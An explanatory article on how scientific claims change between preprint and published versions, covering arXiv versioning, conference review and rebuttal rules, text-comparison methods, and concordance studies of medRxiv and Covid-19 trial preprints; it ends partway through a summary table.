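# How machine learning claims change between preprint and peer-reviewed publication

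## How a machine learning paper comes to exist in several versions

A preprint is a manuscript that its authors make public before peer review is complete. In peer review, other researchers in the field criticise a paper for a journal or conference and advise on whether to publish it. Machine learning researchers commonly post a preprint first and revise it during or after review. The study then exists both as a preprint and as a published version, the text that a journal or conference has accepted and issued. These two texts form a version pair, and they can differ in a number or in how they interpret it.

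Several research groups have compared preprints with their published versions. Most of the large comparisons cover biomedicine, and there is less evidence from computer science. The findings matter to anyone who cites preprints, particularly people who gather evidence on AI safety, where much of the literature consists of preprints and company reports.

Before the internet, physicists mailed unreviewed manuscripts to libraries around the world, according to Scientific American. The server arXiv, which opened in 1991, took over this role. Computer scientists were slow to adopt arXiv. In *Popularity of arXiv.org within Computer Science*, Sutton and Gong (2017) searched it for 82,427 papers from 63 selective conferences. They found 1% of the papers from 2007 and 23% of those from 2017, when the share in machine learning was over 60%. The true shares were probably a little higher, because Sutton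 and Gong counted only exact title matches and missed papers whose titles had changed.

Preprints appealed to machine learning researchers because they were fast. Computer scientists publish mainly through conferences, which typically accept between 10% and 30% of submissions, and a rejected paper waits months for the next deadline, sometimes more than once. A preprint lets people read the work in the meantime. But not every arXiv copy is a preprint. Sutton and Gong found 278 of the 427 papers at the 2017 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) on arXiv. Of these, 204 were posted before the conference announced its decisions and 74 afterwards. Some of the 74 may be postprints, copies that already contain the changes made for the accepted version.

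In biomedicine, the main venue is the journal, where an editor sends the manuscript to reviewers, passes their criticisms to the authors and usually accepts it only after seeing a revised text. The preprint servers bioRxiv, for biology, and medRxiv, for medicine, are newer than arXiv, having opened in 2013 and 2019. Like arXiv, they keep posted papers except in extraordinary circumstances and take corrections as revised versions (bioRxiv, *Preprint withdrawals*, 2023). A biomedical paper therefore tends to go through at least one round of revision overseen by an editor between preprint and publication, whereas a machine learning paper may only be edited somewhat after the decision. Findings about one field may therefore not apply to the other.

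### Results, framing, limitations and publication

Suppose four researchers build TallyBench, a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions for comparing AI models) with 1,200 questions about company accounts. They test six language models and five accountants on it. The best model answers 852 questions correctly, or 71%, and the accountants average 84%.

Those questions and scores are the paper's data and results. Its framing is what the authors say the results mean, how strongly they say it and how widely they say it applies. TallyBench says in its abstract that language models cannot reason about financial documents. A more cautious author could have concluded from the same 71% only that six models did worse than five accountants on these questions. Authors can revise either the framing or the numbers and leave the other unchanged.

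A stated limitation is a weakness of a study that the paper itself describes. The TallyBench paper states that all the questions are in English, but it does not mention that the five accountants work for the same firm, which is just as much a weakness. If the published version of a paper lists more limitations than the preprint, the study has not necessarily got worse, because it may have had the same weaknesses all along.

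A paper's text does not change just because a journal or conference accepts it, and its results can still be correct if it is rejected. Some preprints never appear in a journal or at a conference.

### What arXiv checks, and why the first version stays

The TallyBench paper appears on arXiv on 8 May 2026 as version 1, or v1. Before that, a volunteer moderator looks it over. According to *Volunteer Moderators*, arXiv's description of the role, a typical day may mean screening ten papers in about ten minutes. If a submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and it goes up.

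arXiv moderators check that a submission is a scholarly article of likely interest to researchers and is in the right subject category. They can reject a paper that misrepresents its data, if they notice, but they do not run the code, check the answer key, or give the authors feedback. *moderating principles* (2022), a post by a moderator of arXiv's computational linguistics category, describes the role of a preprint repository as "open distribution, not vetting".

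arXiv has tightened its entry rules lately, mostly in response to a flood of submissions:

- Since October 2025, authors of review articles and position papers in computer science must first get them through peer review at a journal or conference, under the policy in *Attention Authors* (2025).
- Since January 2026, first-time submitters have needed an endorsement from an established arXiv author in their field, as Library Learning Space (2026) reported.
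- Authors who leave unchecked language-model output in a paper, such as references to papers that do not exist, risk a year's suspension, according to CERN Courier (2026).
- Since 1 October 2026, each author may make only two new submissions a month.

Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026) presented the monthly cap as a stopgap. Submissions to arXiv had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. They did not fall at once under the cap, and reached a new record of 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). All of these rules concern who may post, how often and what sort of article, so a benchmark with a faulty answer key can still pass them.

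In June a reader of the preprint tells the authors that their script cut off long tables for one of the six models, and that the model's score should be 58%, not 52%. The authors rerun that model and post v2. The paper's arXiv page now shows v2 by default, but the full v1 remains in the submission history. Under the policy in *Submission Version Availability*, every version that arXiv has made public is a permanent part of the scientific record, partly so that people can verify who had an idea first. Even a withdrawal only adds a new version without full text, and the earlier versions stay readable. Some other venues overwrite the old text.

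arXiv also wants authors to note what they changed. Readers who find no explanation "will generally assume the worst", as *To replace an article* puts it. The note helps because the version number reveals very little. It counts uploads. A v2 may fix a typo, or it may be the accepted paper with a new title and an extra author, and arXiv also takes errata, shortened texts and expanded ones as versions of the same work.

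### Review, and the reply to reviewers

The reviewers read a separate, anonymous copy of the paper. Two days before posting v1, the authors submitted it to the benchmark track of the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the field's leading conferences. NeurIPS made anonymous review the default for that track in 2026, with exceptions for datasets that authors cannot anonymise. A named preprint may be public at the same time, but under the conference's main-track handbook it should not mention that it is under review at NeurIPS, and reviewers must not search for it.

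The main text of the anonymous copy is limited to nine pages. Appendices are extra, but reviewers need not read supplementary material. The page limit can move an experiment or a caveat out of the part that everybody reads, even if nobody judged it unimportant. NeurIPS required data and code in final form by the paper deadline of 6 May, a stricter rule than the one for the prose.

In the NeurIPS 2026 timetable, authors see their reviews on 22 July. The reviewers have scored the paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality. Separately from these scores, they have judged whether the authors adequately addressed the work's limitations, and they are advised to reward candour rather than punish it. One TallyBench reviewer has found 60 questions with more than one defensible answer, another thinks the abstract claims too much, and a third asks where the accountants came from.

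The authors have five days to write a rebuttal, their reply to the reviewers before the decision, and then a week of discussion. They drop the 60 questions, of which the best model had got only 8 right, so its score becomes 844 out of 1,140, or 74%. They can report this in the rebuttal, which can run to 10,000 characters per review, but they cannot upload a corrected paper, and the reviewers' recommendations are still based on the original submission. For now, the 74% appears only in the rebuttal. The reviewers are reading the text from May, so the submission also lacks the June correction.

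ICML also doesn't accept revised papers at this stage, but the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) does. Authors can upload new versions to ICLR while the discussion with reviewers is open, with a tenth page for new results, and software marks the differences from the original submission. Reviewers may ignore changes that depart too far from that submission. A reviewer's complaint can therefore lead to a revised paper before the decision at ICLR, but only to a promise of one at NeurIPS or ICML.

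### From the decision to the last update

Suppose the conference accepts TallyBench. Its authors then prepare the camera-ready version, the final text submitted after review. NeurIPS allows a tenth page and expects authors to update the paper in light of the reviews and discussion. They may edit the title and abstract as long as neither differs substantially from the original. At ICML, changes are optional, and the essential content must stay as the reviewers saw it. An extra page gives authors room for additions such as a new limitations paragraph. FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, grants one in its *Non-Archival Papers* instructions specifically so that authors can address reviewer comments.

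If the conference had rejected the paper, v1 and v2 would still be on arXiv, and the authors could revise the paper and send it to the next conference. Whether the reviews became public would depend on the conference. ICLR publishes every submission with its reviews, including rejected ones. NeurIPS publishes reviews of accepted papers and lets authors opt in to publishing reviews of rejected ones. ICML publishes original submissions and reviews only for accepted papers.

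When a paper is accepted, its arXiv copy stays the same until an author replaces it. A publisher may ask for this. IEEE VIS, a data visualisation conference, tells authors to post the accepted version with a copyright notice and a link to the published paper. Other authors replace the file without being asked, or forget to. Authors normally cannot change a public paper's arXiv page without creating a new version, but they can add a journal reference or a DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication). The TallyBench page could therefore mislead readers by showing the details of the NeurIPS paper above a v2 that still gives the best score as 71%.

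NeurIPS permits minor changes for a short period after the conference, and ICML lets authors revise once more before the paper enters the permanent proceedings.

A journal article may come later, usually with more material. The journal can also come first. NeurIPS (2026) has a journal track for presenting papers that *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* has already accepted. TallyBench goes to a journal as an extended paper, and the reviewers ask for questions in other languages. The revised version adds 400 questions in German and Japanese, which removes the only limitation the paper originally acknowledged.

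| Text | Who prompted the change | Best model's score | Claim in the abstract | Stated limitations | Published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv v1, May 2026 | The authors | 71% of 1,200 questions | Language models cannot reason about financial documents | English only | No |
| arXiv v2, June 2026 | A reader of v1 | 71% of 1,200 (another model rises from 52% to 58%) | Same as v1 | Same as v1 | No |
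| Camera-ready version, autumn 2026 | Conference reviewers | 74% of 1,140 | Six language models do worse than accountants on questions about company accounts | English only; all five accountants from one firm | Yes, at a conference |
| Journal article, 2027 | Journal reviewers, through the editor | 72% of 1,540 | Six language models do worse than accountants on company accounts in three languages | All five accountants from one firm | Yes, in a journal |

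## How researchers measure the change between two versions

To compare a preprint with its published version, a researcher has to find both texts, decide which versions to compare, match their sentences, count the edits and judge how the edits affected the paper's claims. Errors in an early step carry over into later ones, as Lan, Zhang and Dragut warn in *Making Revisions Understandable* (2026), a survey of research on how authors revise texts.

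### Matching a preprint to its publication

The preprint and the published version are on different websites, often with no link between them. The most direct link is a DOI that the author has added to the arXiv record. Klein, Farb and colleagues (2018) matched papers this way in *Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions*. But authors add DOIs voluntarily, and only 44.5% of the 1,015,440 arXiv records that Klein and colleagues downloaded had one.

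Studies of machine learning papers tend to match preprints to published versions by title. Sutton and Gong accepted only exact matches. For *Metag*, a dataset that links reviewers' comments to edits, Sundar, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked up each title in the academic search engine Semantic Scholar and accepted results that differed by up to 5%. Authors who narrow a claim after review may also narrow the title, so title matching probably misses some of the papers that changed most.

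Failing to match a preprint to its published version can also cause a paper to be mislabeled. For *PaperScorer*, Konan, Liu and Liu (2026) trained models to predict which papers conferences accept. They counted an arXiv paper as rejected if it used a conference's template but did not appear in that conference's proceedings. A paper accepted under a new title could therefore be counted as rejected.

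### Choosing which versions to compare

TallyBench has several versions that could be compared, and the measured change depends on which two are chosen. The authors corrected a score after a reader wrote to them, and that correction would count as a change if arXiv v1 were compared with the camera-ready version, but not if the comparison started from v2.

To study the effect of review, researchers need the file that the reviewers read, which is separate from the preprint. Sundar and colleagues approximated it with the last arXiv version uploaded on or before the day of submission. Their rule would exclude TallyBench, because its first arXiv version was posted two days after submission.

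A researcher who takes the latest arXiv version of a paper may get a postprint. Geiger, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Garbage In, Garbage Out?*, checked for this in 135 arXiv papers that used machine learning to classify tweets. They searched for each title, downloaded the published version if there was one, and compared the two files. Of the conference papers, 40 were postprints and 17 were true preprints. If they had treated all 57 as preprints, 70% of the pairs would have shown no change, and the average change would have been less than a third of the figure for the true preprints.

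Their test also had a weakness, because it relied on the text rather than on dates. It counted a paper as a postprint unless the main text differed from the published version, even by one corrected typo. If an author posted a draft and the conference accepted it unchanged, the draft would therefore count as a postprint. A researcher who excluded every "postprint" would exclude the preprints that didn't change in review, and so would overestimate how much papers change. Upload dates help avoid this error. If a paper reached arXiv before the conference announced its decisions, as most of the ICML papers in Sutton and Gong's count did, its first arXiv version is a safe choice for the preprint, but its latest may not be.

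### Venues that overwrite the reviewed file

Conference records may be a better source than arXiv because they hold the submission itself, but the public often sees only the final files on OpenReview, the website where ICLR and NeurIPS run their reviewing. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (2025) notes that anyone who wants to track changes in review scores has to download them twice, once after the first reviews and again after the rebuttal period. In *From peer review nuances to best practices*, Lu (2026) found that later revisions may have replaced the first drafts of papers submitted to ICLR and NeurIPS in 2024 and 2025, and that the revision history cannot be used to recover them.

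In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tried to recover the reviewed versions of accepted ICLR 2026 papers. Only authors and organisers could see the revision histories, and the public file was the camera-ready version. Alharbi searched the Internet Archive for copies saved during the review period and recovered 16 manuscripts. The conference had received 19,814 submissions.

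ICLR lets authors upload revisions while the discussion is open, so the public file of a rejected paper is not always the one the reviewers read. Alharbi assumed that it was. Konan and colleagues found such revisions in the ICLR files they collected, sometimes in coloured text. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) downloaded 50 ICLR 2026 submissions after the decisions came out but before the camera-ready versions replaced them. These files exclude the camera-ready changes but may include changes that authors made during the discussion.

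Researchers who use a revised file instead of the original will underestimate how much a paper changed by the camera-ready version. Readers often can't check for this error. Of the eight studies Lu looked at that used conference papers and reviews, only one specified which version of the papers it used. ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviewing for several language processing conferences, is a better source because it keeps the first draft, the camera-ready version, and the scores from before and after the rebuttal.

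### Aligning sentences

Once researchers have both versions, they pair each sentence in one with its counterpart in the other. Otherwise, a paragraph moved from the introduction to the discussion can look like one deletion and one insertion. An early attempt, *A Corpus of Sentence-level Revisions in Academic Writing* (2014), matched sections by their headings and then sentences by their shared words, to prepare for a study of how strongly authors word their statements.

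Jiang, Xu and Stevens (2022) did this more thoroughly in arXivEdits, a collection of 1,790 versions of 751 arXiv papers. They matched paragraphs by word overlap, then paid crowd workers to judge whether pairs of sentences corresponded. They trained a model on these judgements, and it reached an F1 of 93.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that are right with the share of right answers it finds.

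Across the collection, authors kept 95,110 sentences as they were, rephrased 17,755, deleted 17,315 and added 25,229. Additions outnumbered rephrasings, so a study that compares only matched sentences would miss much of the revision, including any new paragraph on limitations. In the median paper with two versions, 19% of the sentences changed. Authors almost completely rewrote about 3.7% of the papers.

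Physics accounted for 69.7% of the papers and mathematics for 14.8%, so these figures are weak evidence about machine learning. They also cover every kind of revision, whether a reviewer asked for it or the author just wanted to tidy up.

### Counting edits

The usual measure of how far apart two texts are is edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. Researchers can count these in characters or in words. The word-level normalized edit distance divides the number of word edits by the length of the longer text:

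distance = (words inserted + words deleted + words replaced) ÷ (words in the longer text)

A distance of 0 means that the texts are identical, and 1 means that no word could stay in place.

Suppose a preprint says "the method improves robustness" and the published version says "the method may improve robustness on two benchmarks". The authors have inserted "may", "on", "two" and "benchmarks" and replaced "improves" with "improve". That is 5 edits, and the longer sentence has 8 words, so the distance is 5 ÷ 8, or 0.63. If nothing else changes in a 6,000-word paper, the distance for the whole paper is under 0.001, even though the claim is now weaker and applies only to two benchmarks.

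Here are two other ways the authors could have revised the sentence:

| Revised sentence | Word edits | Distance for the sentence | Distance for a 6,000-word paper | What happened to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the method may improve robustness on two benchmarks | 5 | 0.63 | 0.0008 | Weaker and narrower |
| the method does not improve robustness | 3 | 0.50 | 0.0005 | Reversed |
| our approach makes models more robust | 6 | 1.00 | 0.0010 | Roughly the same |

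The revision that reverses the claim has the smallest distance, and the one that leaves the claim unchanged has the largest. The whole-paper distance can also overstate how much the claims changed. Adding a 1,500-word appendix of training details to the 6,000-word paper produces a distance of 0.2, even if no claim has changed.

It helps to calculate the distance separately for each section, as Lu did with drafts and camera-ready versions from EMNLP 2025, a language-processing conference. A rewritten conclusion stands out in an abstract, which has perhaps 200 words. But adding "not" still counts as only one edit, even when it reverses a claim.

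### Klein and colleagues' comparison

Klein and colleagues ran the best-known comparison of this kind. They wanted to know whether academic libraries got anything for the money they paid journal publishers. They reasoned that if publishers improved papers, the published text should differ measurably from the preprint.

They could download 12,202 published papers that matched an arXiv preprint. They then scored titles, abstracts and main texts on five measures, each running from 0 to 1, where 1 meant no difference:

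- the lengths of the two texts
- the edit distance in characters, which they turned into a similarity score
- the Sørensen index and the Jaccard index, two ways of measuring how far the sets of characters in the texts overlap
- cosine similarity, which compares how often each word occurs after software has removed very common words and trimmed word endings

Of the 9,399 main texts Klein and colleagues could compare, 80% scored above 0.9 on cosine similarity. On the similarity score based on character edits, 34% scored above 0.9 and another 51% scored between 0.8 and 0.9. They concluded that the vast majority of published papers were "largely indistinguishable from their pre-print versions".

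The Sørensen and Jaccard indices compare only which characters appear in each paper. Almost any two long papers in English use the same letters, digits and punctuation marks, so even unrelated papers could score well. The two indices are also not independent, because the Sørensen index always equals 2J ÷ (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index.

Cosine similarity compares vocabulary, so it can distinguish a paper about quarks from one about proteins, but it can miss a change in how strongly a claim is worded. Some lists of very common words, which the software deletes before the comparison, include "may". With such a list, "the method improves robustness" and "the method may improve robustness" get a perfect score of 1. For character edits, Klein and colleagues subtracted the number of edits from the combined length of both texts and divided the result by that combined length. Two papers of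 40,000 characters each could score 0.9 despite 8,000 edits, enough to rewrite an abstract, a conclusion and a results paragraph or two.

An upload date before journal publication doesn't guarantee that a file is a preprint. Klein and colleagues first used the latest arXiv version of each paper, and found that 90% of these versions had appeared before the journal published the paper. But journals accept papers some time before publishing them, and authors may post the accepted text in the meantime, so many of these files could be postprints. This hardly matters for a study of what publishers' copyediting adds, since copyediting comes after acceptance, but it matters a lot for a study of peer review.

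Klein and colleagues then repeated the comparison with the first arXiv version, which is better suited to studying the effects of review. The share of main texts scoring above 0.9 on character edits fell by 14.7 points, from 34% to about 19%. The share scoring above 0.9 on length fell by 11.9 points, while cosine similarity barely moved. They took this as further evidence that little changes, but it could equally mean that authors revised a good deal of text without changing the subject of the paper.

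The collection also doesn't resemble the machine learning literature. One journal, *Physics Letters B*, published 7,143 of the 12,202 papers, and Elsevier published 96% of them. Only one of the twenty most common journals is in computer science, and it published 80 of the papers. When Klein and colleagues ran the same analysis on biology preprints from bioRxiv, 62% of main texts scored above 0.9 on cosine similarity, compared with 80% in the first collection, and 3.2% scored below 0.1. They attributed most of the gap to formatting habits. Their study is good evidence that physicists' papers keep most of their wording when published in a journal, but the method could not have detected a change in the strength of a conclusion.

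### Classifying what an edit does

To go beyond raw counts, researchers have labelled each edit by its purpose. For arXivEdits, Jiang and colleagues had two trained annotators label 2,122 edits in 1,000 revised sentences. The annotators classed 28.8% as changes in content, 28.6% as improvements in language, 25.4% as corrections of grammar or typos, and 17.2% as formatting. Their agreement was 0.67 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The team then trained a classifier on the labels. It scored an F1 of 78.9 on the detailed categories, and a simpler version with four broad categories was right 84.4% of the time.

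In *CASIMIR*, Jourdan, Boudin and colleagues (2024) applied the simpler classifier to a much larger collection that is also much closer to machine learning, with 3.7 million pairs of edited sentences from 15,646 OpenReview papers. They also checked the software by hand on 369 sentences. The alignment tool was 89.7% accurate on these papers, compared with the 99% its makers had reported, and the classifier was 80.6% accurate. If the two kinds of error are independent, the software both aligned and labelled only about 72% of edits correctly. These estimates are rough because the 369 sentences came from only six pairs of papers.

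In CASIMIR, 42% of edits changed content, compared with 28.8% in arXivEdits. Jourdan and colleagues attribute the gap to the earlier drafts on OpenReview, which authors still had to revise heavily. This is plausible, but a classifier that mislabels one edit in five could produce part of the gap if it errs towards content. The two teams also used different methods to extract edits.

Even a perfect classifier using the arXivEdits categories would not identify changed claims. The "content" category covers large updates to the science and the addition or removal of major facts. Small changes that make a description more accurate or specific come under "language", so an annotator could easily put a revision to "may improve robustness on two benchmarks" there, along with changes of style.

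*Re3* (Ruan, Kuznetsov and Gurevych, 2024) came closer to what a study of claims needs because it labelled edits to claims separately from edits to facts or evidence. Three annotators labelled each edit in 314 pairs of paper versions, about half from language processing and the rest from F1000Research, a publishing platform that covers fields such as public health and computational biology. On average, the number of edited sentences was 18.45% of the number of sentences in the original paper, or 11.18% counting only edits to facts, evidence or claims. Heavily edited papers often had few edits of this second kind, and Ruan and colleagues suggest that such papers mainly had problems with their English.

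After 15 hours of training, the annotators agreed well overall (0.78 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale similar to kappa), but they tended to confuse claims with facts. One sentence often contains both. For example, "Our method is the most robust, at 74%" contains a claim and a number, and authors may revise both at once. Llama 2, the 2023 language model that Ruan and colleagues tested, got 70% of labels right and also tended to confuse claims with facts. Newer models may do better, but people had the same difficulty.

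### Judging whether a claim changed

The last step is to read the two versions and decide whether they make the same claim. This is hard even for people who know what to look for. Sundar and colleagues gave pairs of annotators 575 cases in which researchers had told a reviewer that they were revising their ICLR 2024 paper, and asked them to mark the edits that carried out each revision. Comparison software finds over 900 differences between the two versions of a typical paper, including the new line that says the paper appeared at ICLR, but only about seven relate to any one revision. The two annotators marked exactly the same edits in 37% of cases. In 59 cases, neither found any edit.

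The best language model in the test was OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in 2026, with an F1 of about 0.40, where 1 is perfect. This probably understates its ability, because Sundar and colleagues kept only the edits that both annotators had marked, so the model lost points for finding a relevant edit that one annotator had missed. Still, researchers who use a model to search two whole papers for changed claims should check a sample of its answers by hand.

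Researchers can make the task easier by comparing one item at a time. A coder, a person who records judgements by fixed rules, reads both versions and notes whether they agree on, say, the main result. This agreement is called concordance, and a concordance rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the researcher defined the item. For example, TallyBench's best score rises from 71% in the preprint to 74% in the camera-ready version, so the versions differ on the exact score. They agree that the best model does worse than accountants, who average 84%. They differ on the conclusion in the abstract, where "cannot reason about financial documents" has become a statement about six models and one set of questions.

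It also helps if the coders don't know which version came first. Someone who expects reviewers to tone papers down may see a weaker claim in whichever version is labeled as published.

### What published referee reports add

Comparing two versions of a paper can show that a claim became weaker, but not why. For machine learning, *ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023) links reviewers' comments to the edits that authors made in response, and Metag does something similar. Journals have traditionally kept their reviews confidential, which made this kind of work difficult outside computer science.

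Nature (2025) announced in an editorial that it would publish the referees' reports and authors' responses alongside every published research article submitted from 16 June 2025 onwards. Authors had been able to opt in since 2020, and *Nature Communications* has published such files since 2016. Authors who opt in may be the ones with the friendliest reviews, and automatic publication avoids this possible bias. Researchers can use the files to count how often a referee asked for a weaker conclusion or another experiment, and how often the authors refused.

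To see what changed, a researcher needs the preprint as well as the referee file, which contains only the argument about the manuscript. Fichtl and colleagues combined the two for 31 papers in *Nature Communications*. They took the reviewers' first reports from the journal and the original manuscripts from Research Square, a preprint server where authors can post a paper when they submit it. They could not include rejected papers because the journal does not make those public, and *Nature*'s new policy also covers only published articles. ICLR publishes the reviews of its rejected papers too, but for recent years the original drafts are hard to find.

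## Changes in data, experiments and numerical results

Medical researchers have done the most to check whether a study's numbers change between preprint and publication. This is relatively easy in medicine because a clinical study usually has a primary end point, the outcome it mainly sets out to measure, such as deaths within 28 days. Researchers can compare the result for that outcome in the two versions.

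### Clinical studies on medRxiv

Janda, Khetpal and colleagues (2022) made the largest of these comparisons in *Comparison of Clinical Study Results Reported in medRxiv Preprints*. They started with the 1,399 preprints first posted on medRxiv in September 2020. Within two years, 77% had appeared in a journal, typically after six months. They then compared the preprint and journal versions of the 547 that were clinical trials, observational studies (which track people's health without assigning them a treatment) or meta-analyses (which pool the results of earlier studies). A little over half of these were about Covid-19.

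Four coders recorded the sample size, the primary end point, its result and the authors' interpretation, mostly from the abstracts. The numbers had to match exactly, so a change from 0.80 to 0.81 made a pair discordant. The interpretation only had to be similar. They found these rates of concordance:

- sample size: 86.4%
- primary end point: 97.6%
- numerical result for the primary end point: 81.1%
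- interpretation: 96.2%
- all four: 74.2%

The numerical results differed in 101 pairs, but in 66 of them the effect had the same direction and statistical significance (whether it passes the usual test for being more than chance) in both versions. Another 17 differed in how many outcomes they reported, and 13 had a different primary end point. In the remaining five, about 1% of the pairs with comparable numbers, the result for the same end point changed direction or significance.

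The most common reason for a different result was a different sample size, which accounted for 46 of the 101 pairs. Of the 73 pairs with different sample sizes, 43 had more participants in the journal article. Authors may have kept collecting data after posting the preprint, or a reviewer may have asked them to include or exclude some patients. Janda and colleagues could not tell which, because papers rarely explain such changes.

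They compared each article with the latest preprint version and, to keep out postprints, excluded preprints that authors had updated after the journal accepted the paper. Using the latest version misses any correction that authors made between the first preprint and the last. The rates were similar when they repeated the comparison with the first versions, which is not very surprising, since only 16% of the preprints had more than one version.

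Janda and colleagues found that numerical results matched less often when preprints ended up in more selective journals. The results matched in 66% of pairs from journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles) of at least 10, compared with 84% of pairs from other journals. An earlier, smaller study by some of the same researchers, *Assessment of Concordance and Discordance Among Clinical Studies Posted as Preprints* (Shi, Ross and colleagues, 2021), looked at 47 pairs from high-impact journals. The main results differed in 12 of the 37 pairs that the researchers could compare, but the interpretation was the same in 45 of 46.

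Reviewers at selective journals may ask for more data, or these journals may attract large studies that are still recruiting when the preprint is posted. Janda and colleagues' data provide some support for the second explanation. When sample sizes differed, the journal article had the larger one in 72% of cases at high-impact journals and 52% elsewhere, but the high-impact figure is based on only 25 cases.

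### Covid-19 trials

Randomised trials, which assign participants to a treatment or comparison group by chance, tend to follow a written plan, so their results should have less room to change. In *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19*, Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) looked at 152 trials posted as preprints in 2021. By October 2022, 119 had appeared in a journal. Two reviewers read the full text of both versions and compared eight items.

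The study classified 65 of the 119 pairs (54.6%) as substantially different. The result for the primary outcome differed in 27.7% of pairs, the secondary outcomes in 23.5%, the secondary analyses in 21.9% and the subgroups in 16.8%. Some of these differences were minor, since adding a separate analysis of patients over 65 was alone enough for a pair to count as different. Changes to subgroups were much more common in journals with an impact factor of 50 or more (32.7%) than in other journals (5.7%).

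Bai and colleagues also measured how much the main results changed. Many trials report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome, such as death, in the treated group with the odds in the comparison group. Bai and colleagues arranged these so that a ratio below 1 meant the treatment helped. Among trials whose results had changed, the median odds ratio in the journal article was 1.01 times the one in the preprint, so a ratio of 0.80 in a preprint would typically become 0.81 in the article. Of the 33 trials with changed main results, 17 had changed their statistical methods, four had changed the sample size and four had changed the primary outcome. The reason was unclear in the other eight.

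In two trials (1.7%), the new results changed the conclusion about whether the treatment worked. One team posted a preprint reporting a benefit, withdrew it because of errors in the statistical analysis, and then published an article reporting no benefit. The other team reported no benefit in its preprint but reported one in its article after switching to a different statistical method. The reason for the switch matters, since researchers can choose a method because it gives the result they hoped for.

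In *Comparison of effect estimates between preprints and peer-reviewed journal articles*, Davidson, Evrenoglou and colleagues (2024) found still more agreement. They used COVID-NMA, a continually updated database of trials of Covid-19 treatments, to compare the first preprint of each of 109 drug trials with its journal article. They checked up to five outcomes per trial, including deaths and serious side effects. The versions agreed on every outcome in 81 trials. Nine trials had a slightly different estimate of the treatment's effect because the number of participants or events had changed. The articles added an outcome in 14 trials and dropped one in six. The effect changed direction in one trial, but no trial changed in statistical significance or overall conclusion. An effect close to zero can change direction without affecting either.

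Davidson and colleagues excluded from their comparison 13 trials whose preprints reported an interim analysis, meaning results from before the trial had finished. The journal articles for these trials had larger samples and longer follow-up. Excluding them makes sense for measuring whether publication changes the results of a finished trial, but a doctor who read one of those preprints in 2020 would have wanted to know whether the numbers were going to change for any reason. If all 13 had counted as changed, the share of trials with a changed estimate would have risen from 8% to 18%.

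### Research early in an outbreak

*Changes in evidence for studies assessing interventions for COVID-19 reported in preprints* (Oikonomidi, Boutron and colleagues, 2020) used the same database as Davidson and colleagues, but in the first months of the pandemic. It included observational studies as well as trials, kept interim analyses and looked for a change in any outcome. At least one result changed in 25 (38%) of the 66 studies that had both a preprint and an article.

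One example is a trial of two antiviral treatments for Covid-19. Its first preprint covered 44 patients, and 24% of those who took lopinavir/ritonavir had side effects. Three weeks later, a new version covered 86 patients, and the figure was 35%. Both figures could have been accurate at the time, but the authors didn't say in the first version that the results were preliminary.

That change happened entirely on the preprint server, as many did. Oikonomidi and colleagues found that results changed between the first and latest preprint versions in 23 of the 91 studies with more than one version. They counted a change as important if the estimated effect moved by at least 10%, or if the result gained or lost statistical significance. Of the 139 studies with more than one preprint version or with both a preprint and an article, 42 had some change in results, and 29 of these had an important one.

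The 2022 outbreak of mpox, a viral disease formerly called monkeypox, let researchers repeat the comparison for a different emergency. In *An evaluation of the preprints*, Sterian, Samra and colleagues (2024) followed 76 preprints from the first four months of the outbreak, 60 of which had appeared in a journal by July 2024. They compared the first version of each published preprint with its journal article. Their sample included 14 kinds of study, from laboratory work to surveys and forecasting models.

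Some aspect of the methods changed in 44 of the 60 pairs (73%), including papers that only described their methods in more detail. Of the 41 studies that reported a sample size, five changed it. Numerical results changed in 32 pairs (53%). The change was minor in 22 of these, such as an estimate of the similarity between two proteins that went from 92.68% to 93.5%. The new numbers made the main conclusion stronger or weaker in eight pairs and reversed it in three, with one study apparently in both groups.

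Six of the eight papers whose conclusions became stronger or weaker presented mathematical or predictive models. In one, the forecast was between 10 and 10,000 additional cases in the preprint and between 10 and 3,000 in the article. One would expect such changes in results that depend heavily on the authors' assumptions, because authors can change an assumption without collecting new data.

Two of the three reversals were in surveys. In one, the authors removed a question and changed the scoring, and participants' knowledge of mpox went from "insufficient" to "sufficient". In the other, 69% of respondents in the preprint intended to have fewer sexual partners and 78% intended to have less sex, but in the article the figures were 31% and 22%. The preprint and article figures for each question add up to 100%, so the authors probably swapped the answers in one version. The third reversal was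 in a study that followed patients over time, where past syphilis became a risk factor for mpox after the authors changed their analysis.

A preprint and its published version can report the same results and both be wrong. Sterian and colleagues also used standard checklists to rate the quality of 25 pairs, and most were of low quality both before and after publication.

### Why the rates differ

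The share of papers that change between preprint and publication depends a great deal on what researchers count as a change. *Comparison of Reports of Epidemiology Studies Posted as bioRxiv Preprints*, by Malički, Jerončić and colleagues, compared 121 epidemiology preprints from before 2020 with their journal articles. Counting any edit, it found changes in the methods section of 99% of pairs and the results section of 95%. More specific changes were less common. Authors added or removed results in 68% of pairs, changed the sample size in 7%, and substantively changed the main results, as stated in the first sentence of the discussion, in 10%.

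*Full publication of preprint articles in prevention research* (Sommer, Sunder-Plassmann and colleagues, 2023) compared 161 medRxiv preprints on preventing disease with their journal articles. The estimate for the primary outcome changed in 16.8% of them, but it changed by more than 25%, or became a different kind of estimate, in only 4.4%. Among the 77 studies that reported whether their results were statistically significant, none changed from significant to nonsignificant or the reverse.

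| Study | Papers | Pairs | What counted as a changed result | Changed result | Changed conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Covid-19 drug trials, no interim analyses | 109 | A different estimate for any of five outcomes | 8% | None |
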